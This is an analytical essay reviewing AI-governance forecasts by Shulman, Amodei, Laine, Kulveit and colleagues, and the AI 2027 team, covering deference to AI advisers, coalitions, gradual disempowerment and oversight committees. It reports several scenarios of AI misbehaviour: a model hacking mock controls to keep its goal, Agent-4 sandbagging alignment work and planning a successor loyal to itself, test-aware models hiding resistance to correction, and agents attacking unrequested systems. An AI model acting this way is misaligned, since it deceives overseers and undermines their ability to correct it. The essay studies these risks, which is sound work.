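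Shulman worries most about governments that already manage what people believe. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he describes a ruling party that measures loyalty and has an AI maximize the score. Officials go through the same programme as everyone else, so the next generation of leaders believes things that their predecessors only found useful. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible, and a system like this might never promote someone like him. Nobody would have to plan the result. Iran's clerics, for instance, might notice that some AIs weaken faith and others strengthen it, then choose the second kind for the population and themselves.

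When asked what anyone could do about this, Shulman offered two modest ideas. Researchers could publicise how the process works, so that rulers don't delude themselves by accident, and AI companies could refuse to supply propaganda models to governments such as North Korea's. The second idea would fail if anyone could download powerful models.

### The hundredth case

In most of Shulman's examples, the leader chooses the goal, such as winning re-election, and the AI works out how to reach it. Although this seems to leave people in charge, they tend to stop arguing with an adviser that is usually right. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how users who see that an AI is consistently competent may begin to defer to it, which creates an informal hierarchy.

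An energy minister might follow her AI's advice in 99 of 100 cases and each time be able to see within a few months that it was good, because a gas contract turned out cheap or a repair prevented a blackout. In the hundredth case, the AI might recommend committing the country for forty years to one type of reactor with a single foreign fuel supplier, based on forecasts that nobody in the ministry can check.

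The adviser's record would be reassuring for another decision like the first 99, because an adviser that failed 3% of the time would get through 99 cases without an error only about one time in twenty. This decision is of a different kind. If the minister had started out thinking there was a 5% chance that the AI had a secret loyalty that would show only in very large contracts, she should still think 5%, because a disloyal adviser would have given the same good advice in the first 99 cases. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) lists a lack of "failure markers" among the dangers of deferring to AI, along with opacity and authority that reinforces itself. Here, nothing in the recommendation shows the minister that it is the one to doubt. Having agreed with the AI 99 times, she may also be poorly prepared to find out. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with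 an AI's conclusion could reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning.

She may still be right to sign. If she thinks the AI is 90% likely to be correct and her own staff 60%, refusing is more likely to be a mistake. But she would probably have signed the opposite recommendation for the same reason, in which case the AI has in effect made the decision.

The minister still has formal authority. She can refuse without giving a reason, wait a year, or consult a rival's AI. She can also insist on a ten-year contract with a break clause, which limits the loss from a mistake she can't detect. Parliament can question and dismiss her, a court may be able to cancel a contract that broke procurement law, and the government can replace the AI. None of these steps requires anyone to understand a forty-year forecast. But having these powers doesn't help her judge when to use them, and the AI may also have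 written her list of options and argued persuasively that break clauses are expensive. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes this point about laboratories, where whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without having final approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. The minister can refuse and perhaps has enough time, but she lacks the information and competence.

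Ministers have always signed things that few of them could evaluate, such as a reactor's safety case. But human experts quarrel in public, leak and resign, and a minister has some experience of judging people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. A vastly more capable AI adviser would understand the minister far better than she understands it. Rost also considers the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people could judge the authority by its record without understanding its reasoning. But Raz limits this to cases where people can still assess the performance for themselves, and the minister can't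 do that until the contract has nearly run out.

Rost's argument concerns an AI with binding authority, so it applies to an adviser only to the extent that no one rejects its advice any more. He thinks institutional design might fix two of the failures he identifies, by limiting the AI's scope and by making institutions more resilient. For the minister, a limit on scope might be a rule against signing any commitment longer than ten years based on advice that no human can check. Without that rule, a government of twenty such ministers would approve twenty of these decisions for every 2,000 it took, and they would tend to be the ones that last longest.

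## Dario Amodei's Machines of Loving Grace (2024)

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals. In October 2024, three months after Shulman's interview, he posted *Machines of Loving Grace* on his own site. The essay describes how the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI" might go well. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each thinking at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

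The essay is a looser forecast than *AI 2027*, with no plot or dated events. Amodei asks what the world might look like if everything goes right, and he calls his answers educated guesses. He is most confident about biology, where he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He calls his ideas about governing "somewhat vague" and possibly too utopian.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this future. It depends on someone building powerful AI soon, which is his company's business, and on democratic governments working closely with companies like his. Keeping advanced chips from adversaries would also hold back his Chinese competitors. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reported that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year and that its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Quartz read that essay as partly "a positioning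 statement". None of this makes the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look hardest at the claim that suits Anthropic best, that democracies have to build powerful AI first. The forecast also has some weight as a statement of intent. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark in *AI 2027* that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the scenario's slowdown ending.

### The coalition of democracies

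Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy in the way he expects it to favour health. It can help either side in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition uses the resulting lead to build a superior military. It also offers a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy, rather as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated and eventually find it better to stop competing. Amodei hopes the coalition could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which he calls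 an "eternal 1991".

Amodei expects AI to help inside autocracies too. Democratic governments could use it to counter propaganda and open information channels that dictators can't block. Dissidents could each have an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

Throughout, the AI works under human orders or gives advice. Amodei gives it no binding role and leaves final decisions to the coalition's governments. He doesn't explain how they would decide together, which matters a great deal if most of the AI is in one country. Suppose twelve democracies form the coalition, and one of them hosts the companies and most of the data centres. The other eleven could outvote that country, but they couldn't switch off its machines. If its president then postponed an election, the coalition would have to expel the member that controls the AI.

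The countries that join later consent only in a weak sense. A government that is offered new medicines and fast growth if it agrees, and faces a superior army if it doesn't, will probably agree. If it is an autocracy, its people may have no say, although Amodei could fairly answer that they had no say in choosing their ruler either. The arrangement is also meant to be hard to undo. A lasting advantage for the coalition is a form of lock-in that would preserve the member states' power whether or not they stayed democratic.

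### Courts, benefits and common ground

Amodei also wants AI to help democracies keep their promises. Laws rely on phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which judges interpret differently. Conventional software could never apply such phrases, but he thinks AI might, because it can make fuzzy judgements that people can repeat and check. He proposes that AI work alongside judges rather than replace them. Researchers would study its training and examine its internal workings for hidden bias, which nobody can do with a human judge.

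Consistency has a drawback that Amodei doesn't discuss. A harsh judge affects the defendants in one court, and a defendant in the next town may do better. If every court consults the same model and it is too harsh about missed bail hearings, for example, the mistake affects every such defendant in the country. An appeal won't help much if the appeal court uses the same model.

Amodei also suggests that AI could monitor police and courts for rights violations, which would make constitutions "more self-enforcing". How much power this gives the AI depends on what it may do when it finds a violation. An AI that tells a judge that officers searched a flat without a warrant is still an adviser, but it has a binding role if it can lock the evidence out of the police database whatever the police chief orders. Somebody would then have to decide which violations are clear enough for the AI to block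 evidence.

Public services are the most practical of his examples. Amodei imagines a well-informed AI that gets each person everything the law entitles them to, whether from the tax office, the health service or the department that issues driving licences, and helps them follow confusing rules. He thinks bad services are a major cause of cynicism about government. A widow who doesn't know that she can claim part of her husband's pension would gain a lot from such a system. But the agency that pays the pension would presumably run it, and a minister under pressure to cut spending could instruct it to answer questions accurately but never volunteer information. The AI would then be working as its operator intended, and the widow might never learn about the pension. She would need either an AI that acts on her behalf or a law that puts her entitlement above the minister's instructions.

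AI could also collect citizens' opinions and look for compromises between them. Amodei points to early experiments by the Computational Democracy Project, some of them with Anthropic.

### An economy that hands out rewards

Economists have long argued about whether a central planner could know enough about people's needs and costs to decide what a country should produce. Amodei is somewhat sceptical that AI could, and he doesn't think governments will or should turn over their economic policy to it even if it could. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave him the counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to understand their customers better than any decentralised process does.

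Later in the essay, Amodei is more open to the idea when he discusses work. He expects people to stay employed for a while because AI will do 90% of a job and make the remaining 10% more valuable. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so cheap and widely capable that this will no longer hold. One possible replacement he lists is a large universal basic income, though he suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. Another is a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give people resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward, "based on some judgment ultimately derived from human values". He adds that all these solutions have "tons of possible problems".

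Amodei presents this as speculation, but it is the one place in the essay where AI would do something close to governing. If most people no longer earn a living by working, the AI's payments are their income, and the rule that sets those payments serves as the wage scale, the tax code and the welfare system. For example, the AI systems might pay a woman who looks after her mother three times as much as her sister, who trains for chess tournaments. Under a basic income, the sister could vote for a party that promised a higher rate, but under this system she would have to find out who had decided the ratio and how to get it changed.

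Amodei doesn't say who would make that judgement. If the company that trains the systems writes it into their Spec, a private firm sets the nation's incomes. If parliament writes it, the result is an unusually detailed welfare policy that an AI administers and voters can repeal. The phrase about human values better fits a third possibility, in which the AI systems infer what people value from what they say and do. That version would be hard to correct. If caring for others pays three times as much, more people will take it up, and many will come to think it the better way to live. When the systems next assess what people value, they will partly be measuring the effect of their own payments.

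Amodei's January 2026 essay makes the difficulty worse. In it, he argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and that the social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage. People who live on payments from AI systems would have lost it. He is surely right that any such arrangement would need a lot of trial and error, but trial and error only works if somebody can stop a trial that has gone wrong.

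The essay's title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over people who have gone back to nature. Near the end, Amodei praises the values of the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction, but doesn't mention the Minds, the vastly superior AIs that run almost everything there. He thinks that simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy add up, over many small decisions, to democracy and the rule of law. This may be why he spends so little time on who would set the AI's judgement. His view is reasonable on whether children should die of preventable diseases, but it helps less with the case of the two sisters.

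### Arms race or suicide race

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), by Max Tegmark, who described the twelve outcomes in *Life 3.0* and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacked the coalition strategy within days. Tegmark argued that companies are closer to building AI smarter than people than to controlling it, so a coalition that rushed to build it first would lose control of it just as a rival would. He called this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner would be no better off than the loser. He wanted the United States and China each to hold their own companies to strict safety standards while continuing to develop AI tools that people can control. Each government would have a selfish reason to do so, since neither wants to lose power to a machine.

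An example with invented numbers shows where Amodei and Tegmark differ. Suppose that a country gains 10 if it builds powerful AI first and keeps control of it, loses 10 if its rival does so, and loses 100 if anyone's AI escapes control, which has a 20% chance of happening if they race. The expected value of winning the race is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, and the expected value of the rival winning is −28. If both hold back, each gets 0. Amodei compares winning with losing to the rival and concludes that democracies should win, whereas Tegmark compares winning with both sides holding back and concludes that nobody should race.

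With these stakes, mutual restraint is better than winning once the chance of escape is above about 9%. Restraint could even last without an enforcer, because a country would only hurt itself by racing while its rival held back. But both governments have to believe the danger is this large, and each has to believe that the other does too. A government that put the chance of escape at 2% would expect to gain 7.8 by racing alone.

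In January 2026, Amodei gave his clearest answer to everyone who wants to stop or slow AI. He called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement. He proposed denying autocracies chips for a few years and using the time gained to build AI more carefully. He thus partly agrees with Tegmark, since he treats speed as a danger. His plan works only if the lead lasts longer than the safety work takes, and nobody knows how long that work will take.

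Tegmark's objection is much weaker if the AI turns out to be aligned, as these scenarios assume, but another objection still applies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary on Amodei's later proposals, points out that democracies claim the right to make rules because the people affected can take part in making them. A coalition weakens that claim when it writes the rules for AI and then presents them to everyone else. Amodei's offer to share the benefits doesn't answer this objection, because a country can receive medicines and still have no vote on the rules.

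### Who might seize power

In the 2024 essay, the threat comes mainly from autocracies, and the coalition's own governments are mostly the remedy. By January 2026, Amodei had listed, in order of severity, those he feared might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted it was "somewhat awkward" for him to name AI companies.

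He includes democracies because, much as Shulman argued, AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards that stop an army from turning on its own population. He fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button". He also describes a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that advises a leader on strategy and could work out how to combine weapons, surveillance and propaganda to take power. The adviser that Shulman hoped would warn a president about a pandemic could do this equally well.

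Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, by constitutional amendment if necessary. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice also have legitimate uses, so he wants them closely overseen, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. The rule would be easy to apply to a ministry that recorded every conversation in the street, but much harder to apply to a president's private strategy sessions with an AI, which leave no victims to complain. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for companies, and suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda.

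In September, Amodei turned to the AI systems themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators first work inside each leading company with the access of an employee, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

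The last step is a clear change from January, when he called himself a sceptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, however, he argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he continued to back limits on chip sales to China. The first step could also help guard against the fourth name on his January list. Evaluators who can inspect how a company trains its models are more likely than outsiders to notice a secret loyalty to the company's owners, although Amodei proposed them for checking safety.

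Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but the governments did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", a blunt version of the reasoning behind the 2024 coalition. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to keep China out of the governance of AI.

Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still maintained that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he defended Anthropic's place at the front of the field, arguing that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices. Zvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which races to superintelligence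 to set an example also encourages the others to race, and that the example is still "woefully inadequate".

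## A History of the Future, 2025-2040: delegation without a single ruler

In January 2026, Amodei wrote of his worry that democracy depends on an economy that needs its people. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) had already illustrated that worry in detail. Rudolf Laine, who posts online as L Rudolf L, published it in three parts on his blog, then in full on the forum LessWrong on 17 February 2025. He deliberately made it extremely specific, with guesses about everything from robot shipments to marriage customs. Its AIs do what people tell them, and no company, committee or machine seizes power, yet by 2040 people have lost control of almost everything.

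### Obedient machines in a crowded market

In Laine's story, researchers at Anthropic learn by 2027 how to train a model so that it will, or won't, let people change its goals. They also learn to change a goal by adjusting the model's internal workings. In one experiment, a model is so determined to write a sad novel that it hacks through mock security controls to undo cheerful edits. After the researchers adjust it, the model is just as determined to write a happy one. Most people conclude that AIs will follow their makers' intentions and that misuse is the remaining danger.

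A commenter under the post said that this assumption amounts to announcing that the problem was solved. Another worried that a model clever enough to recognise a test of whether it resists correction would behave well during the test. Both points are fair, and Laine says little in response. But the assumption makes the rest of the story more useful, because disobedient machines are not the cause of what goes wrong later.

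Several companies build AI with similar abilities at about the same time, and freely available models are never more than a year behind. A rogue AI that tried to take over would therefore have to beat thousands of competent rivals. In late 2027, Anthropic's leaders tell President Trump and other officials that they have built AGI. The officials don't see why this model matters more than the last one, partly because OpenAI and Google have been telling them something different. They make no decision at the meeting about what role AI should have, and the American government never comes closer to making one.

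### The person who signs

By the end of the 2020s, most office workers in rich countries oversee AIs. They spend a few hours a day attending a meeting, checking on the AIs' progress and signing off on decisions that require human approval by law or contract. Companies could dismiss many of them but seldom do, because nobody knows which employees hold essential knowledge, a mass firing can bring an online mob or a hostile politician, and profits are rising anyway. Companies stop hiring instead, so the young suffer first.

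Some American Democrats want to require a human "in the loop", taking part in decisions, across many functions of business and government. Critics object that people would just approve whatever the AI produced and collect a salary. The shrewder supporters reply that this is the intention, since pointless jobs would work as a basic income without upsetting society. Republicans call the proposal a jobs programme for Democratic voters and win the presidency in 2028. The European Union passes a milder version the same year.

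Requiring people to approve AI decisions serves two purposes, controlling AI and keeping people in paid work, and it can achieve the second without the first. Suppose an insurance company must have a manager approve every claim rejection its AI makes. If she spends three hours a day on 2,000 rejections, she has about five seconds for each. If her employer then cuts the time to one hour, the decisions stay the same, and nobody can point to a customer whom the change has hurt. Her employer can keep cutting the time until she is only signing a form.

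In Laine's scenario, competition pushes companies to cut human workers. Companies privately agree that people already aren't really in the loop. Skipping human oversight is legally risky, because governments use AIs to check that people are overseeing the companies' AIs. But even firms that would rather keep their staff have to compete with each other, with fully automated firms and with foreign companies. Between 2030 and 2033, many companies without human workers move to lightly regulated countries, accept somewhat weaker open models and sell to the rest of the world from there.

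This argument is convincing for services that a company can sell online from anywhere, though a government could still apply its rule to every firm that sells to its citizens, wherever the firm is based. It is weaker for courts and tax offices, which have no competitor on their own territory. For those, Laine has to rely on rivalry between states, which puts much more pressure on an army than on a family court.

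In Laine's scenario, AIs around 2030 are vastly better than people at mathematics and code, where feedback is quick, and better than any human at sales calls. They are only about as good as people at long projects where success is hard to define, so humans still make the real strategic decisions in companies and governments, "riding on a vast wave of AI supercognition". That changes as AIs improve at such projects, and by 2040 they do even the executive jobs that depend most on values and long-term judgement, though some are formally still advisers. Owners and officials can give orders, but they see their wealth and power rising, no longer understand how, and have no reason to interfere.

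### Washington, Beijing and the poorer countries

American elections continue throughout. The Republicans narrowly win in 2032, a few months after robots put about a hundred thousand people out of work, and pass a law called the PROSPER Act. It bars robot makers from selling consumer services directly. Citizens can instead borrow money to start local robot businesses, each licensed for a small territory. A man in Prescott, Arizona, might buy ten plumbing robots and hire them out while an AI handles the planning and accounts, so he owns the business but does almost no work.

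Because one robot plumber is much like another, competition would push profits to zero. Licence holders use their connections to keep newcomers out, and marrying into a family with a licence becomes a common way to get ahead. The government does respond to voters' fear of living on welfare, but most voters still end up without property or work. Leading politicians and billionaires rank above the licence holders, and they feel less and less obligation to the public as they realise their position no longer depends on it.

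In 2036, atrocities in Venezuela cause an outcry in the United States. The president learns that pressing a button would change the regime, presses it, and soon does the same to several other countries. The government still responds to public opinion, and an elected leader controls the machines. But the interventions require no soldiers who might hesitate, and Congress plays no part in them.

The Chinese Communist Party gains the most direct control. By 2028, its AI checks nearly every digital message in the country, and the party then automates most of the army so that discontented soldiers can't threaten it. In 2034, the party tells citizens to accept living standards frozen at about $37,000 a head while the state pays for robots. Then North Korea lets much of its population starve and sterilises everyone else except about 10,000 officials. This disturbs the Chinese party's human members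 enough that they meet to agree on how they will rule.

After a power struggle, the party commits to ensuring that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese, the country's majority ethnic group. They will live in families, be free to have children, and consume at least as much as someone on about $40,000 a year in a rich country in 2025. The party will control ideology, culture and strategy for ever.

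The pledge gives the billion people security without their consent, and only the party's own restraint stops a later leadership from abandoning it. One commenter thought governments should make such commitments now, while people still have some power to ask for them. The commenter suggested a guarantee in the US Constitution, and added that aligned AIs might enforce a constitution better than the average president would. Many people would want this kind of lock-in, but it would also make the promise's omissions permanent. Laine's AIs fill places including Xinjiang, home to millions of Uyghurs, with machinery and without human involvement, and he doesn't say where Xinjiang's people have gone.

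Poorer countries first lose their service exports, as rich companies replace foreign call centres with AI, and later their manufacturing. The robots they buy go mostly to the state and the elite, who no longer have to fear rebellion because they have cheap military drones and constant surveillance. In some countries the government feeds people and watches them, and in the worst the rulers torment them for amusement. India, Bangladesh and Brazil close their borders to almost all trade and ban neural networks and robots. They make the clearest deliberate choice about AI of any governments in the story, but they could not defend it if the United States or China objected.

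The two superpowers settle their last great dispute in 2037, after each has launched high-speed projectiles at the other's robot factories on Mars. While the projectiles are still accelerating, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries, and the projectiles switch off their engines and miss. This is a good result, and human diplomats might not have reached it as quickly. But the agreement allocates every other planet without consulting anyone in Europe, Africa or India.

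### What propagates fastest

By 2040, the world's robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people, and manufacturing output is over a thousand times what it was in 2025. Most of it goes into rivalry between states, status contests among the rich and AI projects with hardly any connection to people. Governments treat spending on their own populations much as they treat foreign aid today, as a decent thing to do that no powerful group needs. Laine thinks they would struggle to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. But 1% of an output a thousand times as large would still be ten times what the whole world manufactured in 2025, so people could be much richer than they are now and still control nothing.

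In the closing passage, Laine explains how obedient AIs produce an outcome that no one asked for. A thousand people tell a thousand AIs what to do, and each AI does it. Some instructions give the people who issued them more power than others do, and the next round starts from the new distribution of power. After enough rounds, human wishes have had some influence, but the outcome depends mostly on "what propagates fastest".

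Suppose two groups own equal numbers of robots. The first puts all its output into building more, and its fleet grows fourfold each year. The second spends a fifth of its output on parks and pensions, so its fleet grows 3.2-fold. After ten years, the first group owns about 90% of the robots, even though nobody voted against parks or pensions and every AI obeyed its owner.

A commenter questioned the size of the sacrifice. If the second group needed only 1% of its output to live by its values, the first group would own less than 53% of the robots after ten years. The commenter also thought that AIs could copy themselves with so few errors that their values never drifted. Laine replied that smarter competitors would leave less room for anyone to fall behind, but he conceded that there were plausible arguments both for competition that erodes everything and for an order that nobody can change.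 His own figure of 1% makes an unchangeable order more likely than his ending suggests.

Another reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AIs were fully helpful. An AI that served its owner well could explain that the race was leaving him powerless and propose a deal to slow it down. Laine's answer is convincing for the rich, who like what they see and don't ask, but less convincing for the majority, who have good reason to ask. The story includes many AI entertainers and cult leaders but little about AIs that help ordinary voters organise.

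### How long the process would take

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* came out two months later, liked the scenario but thought its AI progress was much too slow. In Laine's story, Anthropic has superhuman AI researchers in 2028, but progress depends on compute-heavy experiments, and the AIs are not much better than people at judging which ones are worth running. Kokotajlo agreed that experiments would be a bottleneck, but his own calculations put superintelligence less than a year after the superhuman researchers. Laine answered a similar complaint by saying that AI progress never slows in his story. The AIs keep getting smarter, but few things in the world are still limited by intelligence, so people stop noticing.

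The disagreement is then about how fast a robot economy would grow. Kokotajlo expected that, within a year or two, it would grow about as fast as grass, which he took to double in a week or less. Laine's figures for robot labour on Earth double about every five months between 2035 and 2040, but Kokotajlo thought Laine had the robot economy doubling about once a year for decades. The two are therefore closer than he thought, though still far apart. Starting from one square mile of factories, covering Mars takes about 26 doublings, which is six months at Kokotajlo's pace and 26 years at the pace he attributed to Laine. Neither can point to an example of such an economy, and Kokotajlo stressed how uncertain he was.

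The pace matters for government because the human "in the loop" takes years to disappear. Parliaments have to pass laws requiring one, companies have to find ways round those laws, and officials have to lose interest. If the whole change takes one year, whoever controls the leading AI that year probably decides what follows, as the Oversight Committee does in *AI 2027*.

### Would companies replace the state?

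One reader objected that if the companies that build the robots have more force than the police, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have in effect replaced the US government. Laine replied that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and that there is one government but several competing companies. The reader answered that the government is losing competence and would react too late, and that companies with very persuasive AI could convince the public that they were the more legitimate rulers.

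The early part of the story supports Laine's view that the government keeps control of the companies. They need it for power lines, building permits, relief from chip tariffs, and military contracts, so they tend to follow its hints. The Pentagon also acquires its own drones and millions of robot soldiers. But elsewhere in the story, slow actors lose to fast ones, and governments are usually slow. Laine noted that the story stops mentioning companies in the mid-2030s, so it never shows how the government kept control of them. Whether the government or the companies won might make little difference to a family in Prescott with no licence.

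### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made the general case a month before Laine's story appeared on LessWrong. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons: people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems can't work without people. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to apply its laws with some judgement, and soldiers, who might refuse an order. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

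When AI can do the work, the second source disappears and the first gets weaker. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Society can drift away from what people want even if every AI follows its instructions correctly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the remedy depends on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

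Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version in which crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the extreme version, people can no longer count on food or basic freedom. Laine's America is close to the mild version, and his North Korea is an example of the extreme one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and paying their income would give it power over them. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence the state. Rules that require human oversight create a stronger incentive to get round them the more they cost, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Laine's "in the loop"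 laws fail this way. A stopgap that lasted fifteen years would still be valuable if people used the time to find something better.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. The process these scenarios describe could itself interrupt progress, because AI companies need customers, electricity and public permission to build. If millions of people lose their wages, they buy less, and they may vote to block new data centres. Disempowerment could then stall partway. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that AI firms might come to sell mainly to each other and to governments. In Laine's story, two rival superpowers do pay for the robots while Chinese living standards stagnate. The objection is therefore strongest in the early years, when AI companies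 still depend on human customers.

### The Intelligence Curse

In April 2025, Laine returned to the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays written with Drago (Drago and Laine, 2025). The essays focus on the incentives of powerful people. The title refers to the resource curse, a common name for the neglect of citizens in the oil states that Kulveit and colleagues mention. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on every state and large company.

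Drago and Laine start with a company in 2030 that can buy an AI to do a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year. At first the company only stops hiring juniors. In the next downturn it dismisses some, and as the AIs improve, the process moves up through the managers until a few boards replace the chief executive. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. They also list things that could slow the process, including regulation, unions and sceptical bosses. They argue that once most people no longer produce anything the powerful need, the powerful lose their incentive to educate them, keep them healthy or listen to them.

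They deny that this is inevitable. They want to protect the world against AI disasters so that fewer people call for central control, spread AI that helps people work and answers to them personally, and bring institutions closer to the public. Drago has some commercial interest in the second goal because he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

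Laine's story, these essays and *Gradual Disempowerment* agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Laine also contributed to the essays, and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, reviewed drafts of them.

The best objection to *The Intelligence Curse* is that rulers don't act on economic incentives alone. Most pensioners produce little for the market, yet elected governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. In the comments on his story, Laine drew on the historian Christopher Brown to argue that Britons turned against slavery in the eighteenth century largely because it offended their picture of themselves as a free people, and less because of arguments about the slaves' welfare. He thought a similar pride among American and Chinese leaders would do more to protect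 people than a few well-meaning officials. The party's pledge to a billion Han Chinese is an example of this pride, and shows how narrow such protection can be.

People remain useful in some way in all of these cases. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and hospitals. British slaves had no vote, but Parliament needed the citizens who campaigned for them. No country has yet kept the vote after machines replaced every soldier, police officer and tax collector. Whether the vote still counted there would depend on what the machines did when a government ignored an election. Under Shulman's proposal they would refuse its orders, whereas Laine's AIs do as their owners say.

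## AI 2027: the Oversight Committee and the AI it commands

In *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials commands the most powerful AI in the United States, so what happens after an election depends on what a dozen or so people want and how much they trust each other. The story's slowdown ending follows the committee from October 2027 through a presidential election and leaves open whether its members ever give up their power.

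### Five authors and many drafts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports in a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021. Eli Lifland leads the all-time rankings of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style.

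The AI 2027 team started from the present, asked what would happen next, and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. In the tabletop exercises, players took the roles of governments and companies, which forced the team to name specific moves where they might otherwise have written that a clever AI would find a way.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives only his own views, Max Harms explains that choosing the most likely next step each time tends to produce a story in which nothing unexpected happens. Building projects planned this way usually finish late, because each particular accident is unlikely but some accident is likely. He mentions wars, tariffs on chips and a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee's work goes as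 smoothly as the technology's development. No scandal, illness or resignation disrupts it, and the members keep to their own rules for at least a year.

The team wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same crisis as the race ending. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't endorse many of the ending's other choices and consider its assumptions about alignment optimistic. They describe it as a way to muddle through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", not as a plan to aim for.

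### Six votes to four

By September 2027, OpenBrain depends on a model called Agent-4, which does most of its research and guards its networks. Training has taught Agent-4 to care about succeeding at tasks and to treat the rest of its Spec as a nuisance. It secretly intends to make its successor loyal to itself. Another model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they do better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing that work badly. Safety researchers set out the evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times* in October.

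The White House already fears both the model and the company that owns it, OpenBrain. It expands an existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and several government employees. Officials also consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but back off when the company's employees protest. Congress issues subpoenas but does not help design the committee. In a note to an earlier part of the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop the executive branch.

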